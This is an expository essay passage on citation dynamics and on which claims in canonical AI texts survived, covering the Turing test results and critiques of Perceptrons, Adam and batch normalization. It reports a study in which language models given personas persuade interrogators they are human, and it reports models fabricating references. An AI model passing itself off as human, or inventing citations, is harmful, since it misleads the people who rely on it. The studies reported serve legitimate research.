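Seeing a low citation count lowered authors' opinion of a work, but seeing a high count hardly raised it. When the researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings of overall quality, only works in roughly the top tenth gained from having their counts shown, and even a work in the top 1% gained less than a point.

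Fame may still affect how people judge famous works. The respondents had already cited the works and could see the journal and authors' names, so they probably knew which were famous. A gambling researcher, for example, would learn little from being told that Langer's paper has thousands of citations. A better test would use readers who had never heard of the work.

Seeing citation counts did raise authors' ratings of famous works relative to obscure ones. On the same fitted lines, authors who saw no counts rated a work at the 90th percentile of citations about 9 points above one at the 10th, while authors who saw the counts rated it about 13 points above. The extra 4 or 5 points must come from the counts. The 9-point gap without counts could reflect real quality, fame the authors already knew about, or both.

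Of the five ratings, validity comes closest to measuring whether a work's claims are true, and it is the only one on which low citation counts had no statistically significant effect. Teplitskiy and colleagues offer a hopeful explanation, that authors judge validity by firmer standards, and a gloomy one, that authors think citations don't indicate validity, perhaps because fields don't reward it much. It may be too early to explain the difference, since validity ratings fell by 2.1 points (standard error 1.3) and overall quality ratings by 2.9 (standard error 1.2), and the true effects could easily be the same.

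The experiment also can't show that fame makes people read more closely, because the respondents had done their reading years before. Authors did know highly cited works better, but good papers might attract both readers and citations. In 2020 the researchers warned against treating quality as the more fundamental cause of the attention famous papers get. By 2022 they suspected that differences in quality "remain key", which seems the safer view given how small the effects were.

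If a famous claim is false, it can do more harm to authors who read it closely than to those who waste only a sentence mentioning it in passing. An author who read it early and built a project on it may have wasted years.

### Several histories of the same songs

We can't rerun the past fifty years to see whether Langer's paper would become famous again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran that kind of test with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website offering 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a site for teenagers.

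Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. They chose what to listen to, rated it, and could then download it. The others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, which started at zero. They measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group without counts.

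In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, but in the second they appeared in a single column with the most popular at the top, which made other people's choices harder to overlook.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and the inequality was greater with the ranked column. The same song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. This is good evidence of cumulative advantage, because the worlds had the same songs and similar listeners, and differed only in what earlier participants happened to choose.

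Quality still mattered, in that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In the earlier example of two identical papers, by contrast, every way of dividing the citations was equally likely. The best songs had the most unpredictable market shares, since a good song might do reasonably well in one world and dominate the market in another.

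Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd astray*, then tested the effect of false counts. They inverted the songs' true popularity, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular, and showed the result to 12,207 new participants. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

### From songs to papers

The most useful lesson for canonical texts is probably that we can't separate luck from merit by looking at only one history. If we had seen only one of the eight worlds, its hits would have looked like obvious winners. Similarly, a paper like Langer's might have become the classic in its place if a few early readers had cited that one instead, even though we can easily find reasons why Langer's was bound to become one.

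The limits that quality set on a song's success are harder to apply to papers. The experiments measured quality by how much people liked a song when they couldn't see anyone else's choices. The equivalent for a paper is its appeal to researchers who don't know how often others have cited it, and Gelman found Langer's paper well written and convincing. So even if the most appealing papers rarely do badly, false claims may do very well if they are appealing.

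Papers also differ from songs in that researchers can test a paper's claims, publish the results and argue about them for decades, which should favour true claims. The music market had no counterpart to the 2021 experiments on choosing, so we can't use it to estimate how much a refutation would slow a runaway success.

Salganik and colleagues think social influence is much stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics, far more products and ways for people to share opinions. Textbooks, prizes and conference talks are rough equivalents in research. But unlike a teenager downloading a song, a scientist who cites a paper has to defend the choice to referees.

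Pierre Azoulay and colleagues have come closer to a test with real papers, by following life scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious appointment. MIT News' *How the ‘Matthew Effect’ helps some scientific papers gain popularity* reports that the scientists' new status increased citations to their work. The Hospitalist's *Researcher status affects paper popularity, study suggests* puts the increase at 12% above the expected level, and much higher for papers published shortly before the appointment. The appointment couldn't have improved papers that were already in print. But the overall increase was modest and went mainly to recent papers, so a later honour probably does little for an old classic.

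### References suggested by language models

Many authors now ask language models to suggest references. The models learn from the existing literature, so they might recommend the same famous works even more often than people do.

Two experiments compared models with human authors. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) used papers from four leading AI conferences, all published after the end of GPT-4's training data. They hid the references and had OpenAI's GPT-4 suggest the missing citations without searching the web. GPT-4 favoured highly cited papers more than the human authors did. According to PromptLayer's summary of the work, *Do Large Language Models Inherit Our Citation Biases?* (2024), this was still true after the researchers controlled for publication year, title length and venue.

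*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) compared reference lists written by GPT-4o with real ones. According to *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), a later article on bias in models' choices, GPT-4o strongly favoured highly cited and more recent works, and also preferred short titles and prestigious venues. So GPT-4o seems to exaggerate the human preference for famous work but not for old work.

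A model may also suggest papers that don't exist. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models and looked each one up in CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano from OpenAI, Haiku 3.5 and 4.5 from Anthropic, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick from Meta, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Small 3. Naser scored each reference out of 100 for how well its title, authors and year matched a real publication, with the title counting for 60%, and treated any reference scoring below 80 as fabricated. Fabrication rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5.

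These rates are probably too high. More than half of the "fabricated" references scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had another model search the web for 75 references in this range, 71 turned out to be real. If we count them as real, the rates run from 9.3% to 23.8%. Many of the errors were therefore garbled details of real papers, much like the misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury studied.

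The references that passed the stricter test had a median of about 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while Naser puts the typical paper in these fields at 50 to 100. People's references also go mostly to famous work, so this gap doesn't show that models favour it more than people do. Suppose nine papers have 10 citations each and a tenth has 910. The median paper has 10 citations, but 91% of the references are to the tenth. A fair test would compare the models' references with human reference lists, as in the two earlier experiments.

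Naser also found that every model fabricated a smaller share of references when asked for "seminal and foundational" works than for "recent and influential" ones. The rates were 55.0% and 74.1%. Both are well above the 42% for all references, so they can only describe part of the data, and the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. An author who asks a model for references and deletes the fabricated ones will therefore probably end up with a larger share of old works than the model first suggested. A reference that at least three models suggest is also much more likely to be real, but an author who keeps only those will presumably lose good papers that few people know.

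None of these experiments covers the leading models of autumn 2026, and most of Naser's ten were small, cheap versions. All three also had the models work from memory. A model that searches the web might suggest newer papers, or it might favor highly cited ones because search engines rank them first. The experiments also don't show whether models avoid refuted works. A model trained on thousands of papers that cite Langer, and only a few dozen that cite the 2021 replication, will presumably suggest Langer.

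### Telling authors about a replication

Observational studies can't easily show whether authors who leave out a failed replication know about it. *FLoRA-Notify* (Wallrich, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that could. It covers preprints (papers posted online before journal publication) on servers hosted by the Open Science Framework. If a preprint cites a study that someone has tried to replicate, its authors may receive an email saying so. A control group receives no email.

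The researchers assign whole clusters of co-authors to either the email group or the control group. If Alice has written with Bill, and Bill with Carly, all three go into the same group, even if Alice has never met Carly. Otherwise Bill might receive an email about one preprint and apply what he learned to another in the control group, which would make the emails look less effective than they are.

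The main outcome is whether a later check finds that the preprint's authors now cite at least one relevant replication or have dropped the citation to the original study. The researchers also ask email recipients whether they already knew about the replication, whether the notice was useful and what they intend to do. The protocol dates from March 2026. The wider project's page, FORRT's *Making Replications Count*, lists the protocol but no results.

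Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of the preprints in the control group improve and 24% of those in the email group do. The emails would have caused the difference of 20 percentage points, which would suggest that ignorance caused at least that share of the omissions. If about 4% of the preprints in each group improved, ignorance would be a much less convincing explanation.

Not all of the other 76% of the email group would be indifferent. Some would never have opened the email. Others might have a paper in press and see no point in revising the preprint, or have read the replication and found it unconvincing. The survey answers could help separate these groups. An author who already knew about a failed replication and left it out was not ignorant, while one who learned of it from the email, accepted it and still planned no change looks indifferent. But the answers will come only from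 people who choose to reply, and some may falsely claim they already knew.

Authors who get an email also learn that somebody has looked at their references, and some may add a citation mainly to avoid embarrassment. The trial can't separate this from the effect of the information, because the control group gets no emails. A second control group, with emails about some harmless detail of their references, would help.

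FORRT classes the replications in its library as successful, failed or mixed, and an author who adds a successful one also counts as having improved the preprint. We would need separate results for failed replications to learn about refutations.

The emails can only cover studies in the library they draw on. In *Did you know this study was replicated?*, Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler say that the library contains over 2,100 pairs of original and replication studies, but is neither comprehensive nor representative.

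An earlier trial applied the same idea to retractions. The Bennett Institute's *RetractoBot* randomly selects retracted papers and emails the authors who have cited them. Its main outcome is how often people cite the retracted papers over the next 12 months. It therefore tests whether a warning changes what authors cite later, whereas FLoRA-Notify tests whether they correct what they have already written.

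Both trials reach authors after they have cited the work. FORRT also offers a browser extension that shows replications and retractions beside papers in search results, including Google Scholar results, which already show citation counts.

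## Cases from machine intelligence: which claims survived

The most famous texts on machine intelligence contain forecasts, theorems, proposals and explanations. Few report a repeatable experiment, so warnings about failed replications are little help in judging them. We can still check what became of each claim as it was originally worded.

Five good test cases are Alan Turing's 1950 article on whether machines can think, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1976 lecture on symbols, and two 2015 papers on training neural networks. They are a hand-picked set of famous works whose claims fared very differently, so we can't use them to estimate how often claims in canonical texts hold up.

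We call a claim upheld if later proof or evidence supports it, refuted if later evidence goes against it, and untested if nobody has run a test that could decide it. A claim is dropped if later authors stopped using it, whether or not anyone tested it. We should also include claims that a text's admirers rarely mention, to reduce the problem of hindsight.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" and immediately replaced it. He thought that answering it from the ordinary meanings of the words would amount to taking a Gallup poll. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.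 Later in the article, the machine competes against a man instead of a woman. Researchers now usually ask the interrogator to tell a machine from a human.

Turing's replacement question, like a definition, can't be true or false. He also claimed less for it than people sometimes suppose. He accepted that a machine might do something worth calling thinking and still lose the imitation game, just as a man pretending to be a machine would be exposed by his slow arithmetic. Losing is therefore weak evidence that a machine can't think, and only a win would count for much.

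The article also contains claims that can be true or false.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states | Upheld |
| By about 2000, an average interrogator will be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes | Refuted on the date, but true by 2025 |
| About a billion binary digits of storage will be enough | Untested |
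| By 2000, people will speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them | Refuted |
| Teaching a simple machine will be quicker than programming an adult mind by hand | Upheld |
| Teaching it will take about as much work as teaching a child | Refuted for current systems |
| The statistical evidence for telepathy is overwhelming | Dropped |

Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) is the best test of the main forecast. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. Some of the language models received only brief instructions. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

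| System | Interrogator chose the machine | Interrogator was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

A machine meets Turing's 70% limit if it fools the interrogator at least 30% of the time. Four of the six systems did so, although two of them, language models without a persona, narrowly missed the limit among undergraduates. Jones and Bergen set a harder standard, that interrogators should do no better than chance. Only the systems with a persona met it in both groups of participants.

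Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games in an earlier online test, compared with 66% for human participants. But interrogators in that test judged one witness at a time, which is probably easier for a machine than direct comparison with a person. When other researchers ran the three-party game with older language models, interrogators spotted the machine more than 90% of the time. Turing's forecast seems too far off to call roughly right, even though he wrote "about fifty years", because the error is half that length.

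Turing made his forecast about the imitation game for computers that could store about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes. The 405 billion parameters of LLaMa-3.1-405B take up 3.2 trillion bits even at eight bits each, more than 3,000 times Turing's figure. This doesn't refute him, because he was guessing how much storage the game requires, and somebody may still write a much smaller program that passes.

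Turing's forecast about language was less accurate. In 2000, educated people who spoke of machines thinking still expected an argument, and in 2025 Jones and Bergen described an ongoing debate about whether language models are intelligent.

### The child machine and the telepathy-proof room

Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He calculated that at that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the program, if they threw nothing away. To save time, he proposed programming a simple machine that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it. The experimenter would test how well one child machine learned and then change it, much as natural selection changes a species, but with more foresight.

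Turing's idea of teaching a machine looks prophetic now, since language models learn from the statistics of text and from feedback on their answers. He also noticed that rewards and punishments carry too little information to teach much by themselves, so the machine would need another channel. He expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the machine, which is true of the people who train language models.

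But the resemblance is easy to overstate. Turing also considered building a complete system of logical inference into the child machine, with definitions and propositions filling most of its storage, and he didn't choose between the two designs. He assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child, whereas companies train language models on far more text than any child hears or reads. He had tried to teach a simple machine himself, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

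Turing's passage on telepathy is harder to present as prophetic. The last of the nine objections he answered was that people might have extrasensory perception and machines might not. He took this seriously because he thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, though he wished he could discredit it. In his example, a telepathic man names the suit of a hidden card correctly 130 times out of 400. Someone guessing at random would average 100, and would reach 130 less than once in a thousand attempts. A computer could only guess, so the interrogator would identify it. Turing proposed putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room" to prevent this.

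Researchers have never established a telepathic effect that others can reliably reproduce, so Turing's claim about telepathy is close to refuted. Authors who cite the article mostly leave the passage out. Jones and Bergen discuss several details that Turing left open, such as who the interrogators should be and whether to pay them for right answers, but they don't discuss telepathy. Leaving it out doesn't affect Turing's other claims, which don't depend on it, but it does make him look like a better judge of evidence than he was.

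### Whether passing shows thinking

Even a clear win may not show that a machine thinks. Turing quoted a 1949 lecture by Geoffrey Jefferson, who required a machine to write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and to know it had written it. Turing replied that by this standard we couldn't know that other people think either, so we adopt a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined asking the sonnet's author whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and being told that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. He doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss a machine that could keep giving answers like that.

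Philosophers have since described machines that would be credited with thought under the polite convention without deserving it. In John Searle's 1980 example, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Ned Block's 1981 example is a machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation that could fit into the time allowed, and looks up its next line. Nobody could build Block's machine, because there are far too many possible conversations, but it shows that good replies alone are not enough to establish thought. The polite convention doesn't resolve this objection, because we have good reason to believe that other people don't work by looking up stored replies, and we would need similar evidence about a machine.

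The 2025 results add a more practical worry, that success in the test can depend on conversational style rather than intelligence. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona, with instructions to use slang and leave out full stops, doubled its success rate but can't have doubled its intelligence. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, partly because some interrogators thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

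Turing expected that the machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. In his sample dialogue, a witness adds 34957 to 70764 and gets 105621, which is 100 too low. In Jones and Bergen's 2025 study, interrogators who judged a witness human because it didn't know something tended to be right, and the persona prompt told the models not to show broad knowledge. Jones and Bergen argue that tricks of style can't fully explain the models' success, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This is a good reason to think the test is demanding, but they agree that it directly measures likeness to humans, and that intelligence is only one part of that.

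Most discussion of Turing's article concerns the test. Jones and Bergen quote Robert French's judgment in 2000 that the article had produced more commentary and controversy than any other in artificial intelligence, and they cite a count of more than 800 claims and counter-arguments. The article has become a concept symbol for the test, which Turing might not have minded. An introduction to the article quotes his friend Robin Gandy, who remembered Turing writing it quickly and with enjoyment, as propaganda for the view that computers could behave intelligently.

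### What Minsky and Papert proved

People often cite *Perceptrons* for a claim the book doesn't make. A perceptron, in the form the book analyses, takes a grid of black or white points as input. Each of its detectors responds to the pattern on some of the points. The machine multiplies each detector's output by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. It learns by changing the weights.

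One of their theorems is that a perceptron can compute parity (whether the number of black points is odd) only if at least one of its detectors takes input from every point on the grid. On a 20 by 20 grid, that detector needs input from all 400 points.

The smallest case has two points. The machine must answer "yes" when exactly one of them is black, which is the logical function known as exclusive or (XOR). Suppose that each detector sees only one point, that their weights are *a* and *b*, and that the threshold is *h*. Then the machine has to satisfy

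a > h, b > h, a + b ≤ h and 0 ≤ h

The first two conditions make *a* + *b* greater than 2*h*. Because *h* isn't negative, 2*h* is at least *h*, so *a* + *b* is greater than *h*. This contradicts the third condition, so no choice of weights will work.

Suppose a perceptron has one detector for each of two points, each with a weight of 1, and a third detector, with a weight of −2, that responds only when both points are black. The total is 0 with no black points, 1 with one and 0 with two, so a threshold of 0.5 always gives the right answer. A perceptron can therefore compute XOR, provided one of its detectors takes input from both points.

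For larger grids, suppose each detector depends on at most *k* of the *n* points. Parity depends only on how many points are black, so we can average the weights over every rearrangement of the points without changing the answers. The total is then a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the number of black points. To get parity right, the total must be at or below the threshold for 0 black points, above it for 1, at or below it for 2, and so on up to *n*, which means crossing the threshold *n* times. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a fixed level at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*.

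This theorem still holds because its proof is correct. It doesn't cover networks with many layers, in which some units feed their outputs into others and the network learns the weights at every layer. Minsky and Papert treated these separately, and called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". That judgment was wrong. Researchers revived neural networks in the 1980s by training networks with several layers, and today's language models have many layers.

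Minsky and Papert made a better judgment in the same passage. A learning theorem guarantees that a single-layer perceptron will find suitable weights if any exist. They saw no reason to expect this guarantee to carry over to many layers, and nobody has an equally general one for the deep networks that companies train now.

The cruder claim is that the book proved neural networks couldn't compute XOR, or couldn't work at all. *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how people came to read it that way. In the official history, Minsky and Papert had shown that further progress with neural networks was impossible, so researchers had to abandon them. Researchers in the area had interpreted the results in various ways, but Olazaran argues that this reading prevailed as symbolic AI, which programs computers to manipulate symbols by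 explicit rules, became an established field with its own funding and authority. The official history changed again when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

Like Connell's account of how sociology got its founders, this history may explain why people believed a claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. The theorem's conditions and the later success of multilayer networks show that this one is false. Olazaran's longer history, *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993), describes the training of multilayer networks as a "reverse salient", a part of a technology that lags and holds back the rest. That was a real technical problem, whatever people's interests were. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The Perceptron Controversy* suggests a second problem, that useful networks would have needed unaffordable amounts of hardware at the time.

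Papert (1988) complained that the standard history had cast him in a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and modelled on the brain, the other artificial. Authors now often cite *Perceptrons* either for XOR or as the work that stopped neural network research for a decade or more. The first kind of citation is accurate if it mentions which inputs each detector can use. The second is a historical claim about the book's influence, which we can't check by reading the book.

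### Newell and Simon's symbols

Symbolic AI had its own canonical statement, the physical symbol system hypothesis. Newell and Simon (1976) proposed it in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer science as empirical inquiry*: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

A physical symbol system contains physical patterns, called symbols, which it can combine into expressions. It also has processes for creating, copying, changing and destroying these expressions. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. Newell and Simon hypothesized that being a physical symbol system is both sufficient and necessary for general intelligence. By sufficient, they meant that we could organize any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent, and by necessary,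 that anything generally intelligent will turn out to be a symbol system when we analyse it.

Neural networks seem to be a counterexample to the hypothesis that intelligence requires manipulating symbols. A language model learns millions or billions of numerical weights, and its knowledge of dogs is spread across many of them. Nobody gives the model a symbol for "dog" and rules for using that symbol. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the network runs on a digital computer, which only manipulates patterns of 0s and 1s. Whether networks refute the hypothesis or fit it depends on which of these patterns count as symbols.

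| | Symbols stand for things and combine by rules | Any digital pattern is a symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient for intelligence | Untested | Upheld if any digital computer is generally intelligent |
| Necessary for intelligence | Refuted if a network without such symbols is generally intelligent | Doubtful, because of the brain |

On the second reading, the hypothesis is only that intelligence can take a digital form. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* quotes David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau's objection that sufficiency is then "a given, unless one is a dualist or some other sort of mystic". Neural networks don't contradict the hypothesis on this reading, because it is a claim that symbolic AI's opponents already accepted. The reading also makes necessity harder to defend, because human brains are intelligent and don't seem to be digital. Turing wrote that the nervous system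 is certainly not a discrete-state machine.

A more interesting defence is that a network might learn internal patterns that function as symbols even though nobody designed them. Newell and Simon's definition of designation could allow this, since it depends on what a pattern does in the system and not on who put it there. But a symbol system also needs patterns that it can reuse and combine into structured expressions. Researchers can look inside large networks to investigate whether they have such patterns and whether their abilities depend on them. The stronger reading of necessity is in serious doubt, but it would be premature to call it refuted until researchers agree on an answer.

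The stronger reading of the sufficiency claim is untested because it is hard to test. Decades of work on hand-written symbolic programs produced nothing generally intelligent, but a defender can always say that the programs were too small or badly organized.

Newell and Simon proposed a second hypothesis, that symbol systems solve problems by search, generating and modifying expressions until one is a solution. Search is still a standard method in computing. But as a general law of intelligence, it has the same difficulty as the first hypothesis, since we could describe almost any series of calculations as a search.

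Both supporters and opponents cite the lecture, including Newell in his own 1980 article on symbol systems, Block in his 1981 article on behaviour and intelligence, and Tim van Gelder in his case for treating the mind as a dynamical system, meaning one that changes continuously over time. Van Gelder cites it as the standard statement of the view he wants to replace. As with Durkheim, long citation here shows that the argument is still going but doesn't show who is right.

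### Adam and its convergence theorem

The two papers from 2015 are much younger than the other texts, but old by the standards of machine learning. Researchers kept using both methods after part of the theory behind each had failed.

To train a neural network, a computer repeatedly changes the network's parameters to reduce its errors. The gradient shows which way to change each parameter, and how steeply the error rises or falls. Kingma and Ba (2015), in *Adam*, presented a method that sets a separate step size for each parameter, based on how large its recent gradients have been. In a simplified form, the method is

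vₜ = β₂ × vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) × gₜ²

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − (α ÷ √t) × gₜ ÷ √vₜ

Here *x* is the parameter, *g* is the gradient, *v* is a running average of squared gradients, and *t* is the step number. The setting α controls the overall step size, and β₂ controls how long old gradients affect *v*. The full method also averages the gradients themselves, using a setting β₁.

Kingma and Ba claimed that Adam worked well in practice, and they also gave a theorem about its regret, which is the method's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed value of *x* chosen in hindsight. They claimed that for a broad class of simple problems, the average regret per step shrinks to zero, so the method ends up doing as well on average as the best fixed choice.

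*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first presented in 2018) gives a counterexample with a single parameter, *x*, that must stay between −1 and 1. The loss is C*x* on the first step and −*x* on the next two, where C is greater than 2, and this pattern repeats every three steps. With C = 3, the loss over three steps adds up to 3*x* − *x* − *x* = *x*, so the best fixed choice is *x* = −1.

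"On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond" sets β₁ to 0 and β₂ to 1 ÷ (1 + C²), which is 0.1 when C is 3, and starts at *x* = 1. The table shows the first six steps with α at 0.5, a value the paper's proof allows.

| Step | Gradient | v | Change in x | New x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8.10 | −0.53 | 0.47 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.71 | +0.27 | 0.74 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.07 | +0.28 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8.21 | −0.26 | 0.74 |
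| 5 | −1 | 1.72 | +0.17 | 0.91 |
| 6 | −1 | 1.07 | +0.20 | 1 |

On steps 3 and 6 the parameter *x* would pass 1, so the method sets it back to 1. The first gradient of each cycle is three times as large as the others and points the right way. But Adam divides it by the square root of *v*, which that gradient has just increased, and this removes most of its advantage. By the next step *v* has fallen sharply, and the two small gradients together push *x* all the way back. Reddi and colleagues proved by induction that this happens in every cycle.

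Adam therefore returns to 1, the worst point available, every three steps. Its regret grows by at least 2C − 4 in each cycle. When C is 3, that is at least 2 per cycle, so its average regret never falls below two-thirds per step. Ordinary gradient descent does much better because it uses the gradients at full size. With the same α and starting point, it is at 0.14 after three steps, −0.18 after six and −0.40 after nine.

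The counterexample also shows the mistake in the original proof. Kingma and Ba had assumed that the effective step size, α ÷ √t ÷ √v, never increases, but it rises from 0.18 to 0.27 between the first two steps in the table. Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant called AMSGrad, which prevents such increases by using the largest *v* so far in place of the current one. In the example, AMSGrad reaches 0.70 after three steps instead of returning to 1.

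The example uses a β₂ of 0.1, far from the usual 0.999, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ less than the square root of β₂, including the usual ones, Adam fails on some problem. They also ran a test with β₁ at 0.9 and β₂ at 0.99, in which a gradient of 1010 appeared once every 101 steps and the rest were −10. Adam again settled at the worst point, while AMSGrad found the best one.

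Reddi and colleagues, however, fix the settings first and then construct a problem on which the method fails with those settings. This leaves open whether some settings would work for a given problem. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) makes this objection and argues that the original method does converge when the settings suit the problem. The theorem as Kingma and Ba stated it is still refuted, but a weaker guarantee may be true.

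AMSGrad, introduced as a correction to Adam, also had a flawed convergence proof. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that the proof treated some settings as equal when they weren't, the same mistake as in the original proof for Adam. They supplied a new proof, so AMSGrad kept its guarantee.

Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, although Adam has weaker guarantees, according to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026). ICLR (2025) gave the original Adam paper, which had appeared at the conference, a Test of Time award and called Adam the default optimizer for countless leading models. The organizers praised its speed, stability and versatility but did not mention the regret bound. Every use of Adam tests it, as with the 1976 protein method, but rare large gradients like those in the counterexample could still slow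 training on a real problem without anyone noticing the cause.

### Batch normalization and its explanation

A neural network processes training examples in small batches. Batch normalization takes the values that a unit produces for one batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The values 2, 4, 6 and 8 become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies the results by one learned number and adds another.

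Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, reported that their method let an image classifier reach the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. Each layer of a network receives its inputs from the layer before, so when training changes the earlier layers, the distribution of inputs to the later ones changes too. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift. They thought it slowed training and that their method helped by reducing it.

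The method succeeded, and people widely accepted the explanation along with it. By 2018 the paper had more than 6,000 citations, according to *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018). Santurkar and colleagues found little concrete evidence for the explanation and decided to test it.

The first experiment in "How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" (2018) compared three versions of an image classifier: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalization. The noise had a different mean and variance at every step, to bring back the instability that batch normalization was supposed to remove. The noisy network trained almost as well as the normalized one and much better than the plain one, even though its inputs were less stable than the plain network's. Stable inputs therefore can't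 be the main reason the method works.

The same noise stopped the plain network from training at all. So part of the original intuition was reasonable, because unstable inputs can do serious harm. A normalized network seems to tolerate the instability, and it trains faster for some other reason.

Santurkar and colleagues also tested a broader definition of internal covariate shift, in case Ioffe and Szegedy had meant more than changes in the mean and variance of a layer's inputs. They computed the gradient for one layer, updated all the earlier layers, and computed it again. If the earlier layers' changes disrupt the later layer's task, the two gradients should differ. The difference was about as large with batch normalization as without it, and sometimes larger. In a simple 25-layer network, the two gradients were nearly identical without batch normalization and almost unrelated with it,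 but the normalized network still trained better.

Their own explanation is that the method makes the loss smoother, so the gradient at one point is a better guide to what happens a little further along, and the computer can safely take larger steps. They measured this directly and proved that it holds under certain conditions. Other ways of normalizing the values gave similar smoothness and training speed, although they made the distributions shift more than in a plain network. This is good evidence, but less direct than the noise experiment, because they didn't remove the smoothness from a normalized network to see whether the benefit disappeared.

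*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) repeats a point by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, that nobody had rigorously shown that batch normalization works because of covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) still teaches the method but says that Ioffe and Szegedy's original explanation "seems not to be a valid explanation". It adds that their idea deserves no more criticism than thousands of equally vague claims in machine learning papers.

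Batch normalization is less widely used than Adam in 2026. IEEE's *Batch normalization*, an undated reference page, describes it as standard in convolutional networks, which mainly process images. Large language models generally use normalization methods that don't depend on the other examples in the batch.

The 2015 batch normalization paper received a Test of Time award at ICML in July 2025. The title of the accompanying talk, *Batch Normalization: the right, the wrong, and the unexpected*, suggests that the speakers were willing to discuss what had failed. But ICML's *Test of Time Award* page reprints the original abstract without comment, so anyone who relies only on that page will still think the method works by reducing internal covariate shift.

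## Cases from AI risk: which claims survived

The best-known early texts on AI risk mostly make conditional claims, for example that a machine cleverer than any person would quickly design even cleverer ones. Nobody has built such a machine, so many of these claims are still untested after decades of citation. We can still check the forecasts with dates, and ask whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

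The texts are Norbert Wiener's 1960 article on automation, I. J. Good's 1965 paper on "ultraintelligent" machines, Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper on AI "drives", and Nick Bostrom's 2012 article and 2014 book. They were hand-picked, like the texts on machine intelligence. The labels "upheld", "refuted", "untested" and "dropped" mean the same as before.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

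Wiener was an MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main evidence was a program that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who had programmed it.

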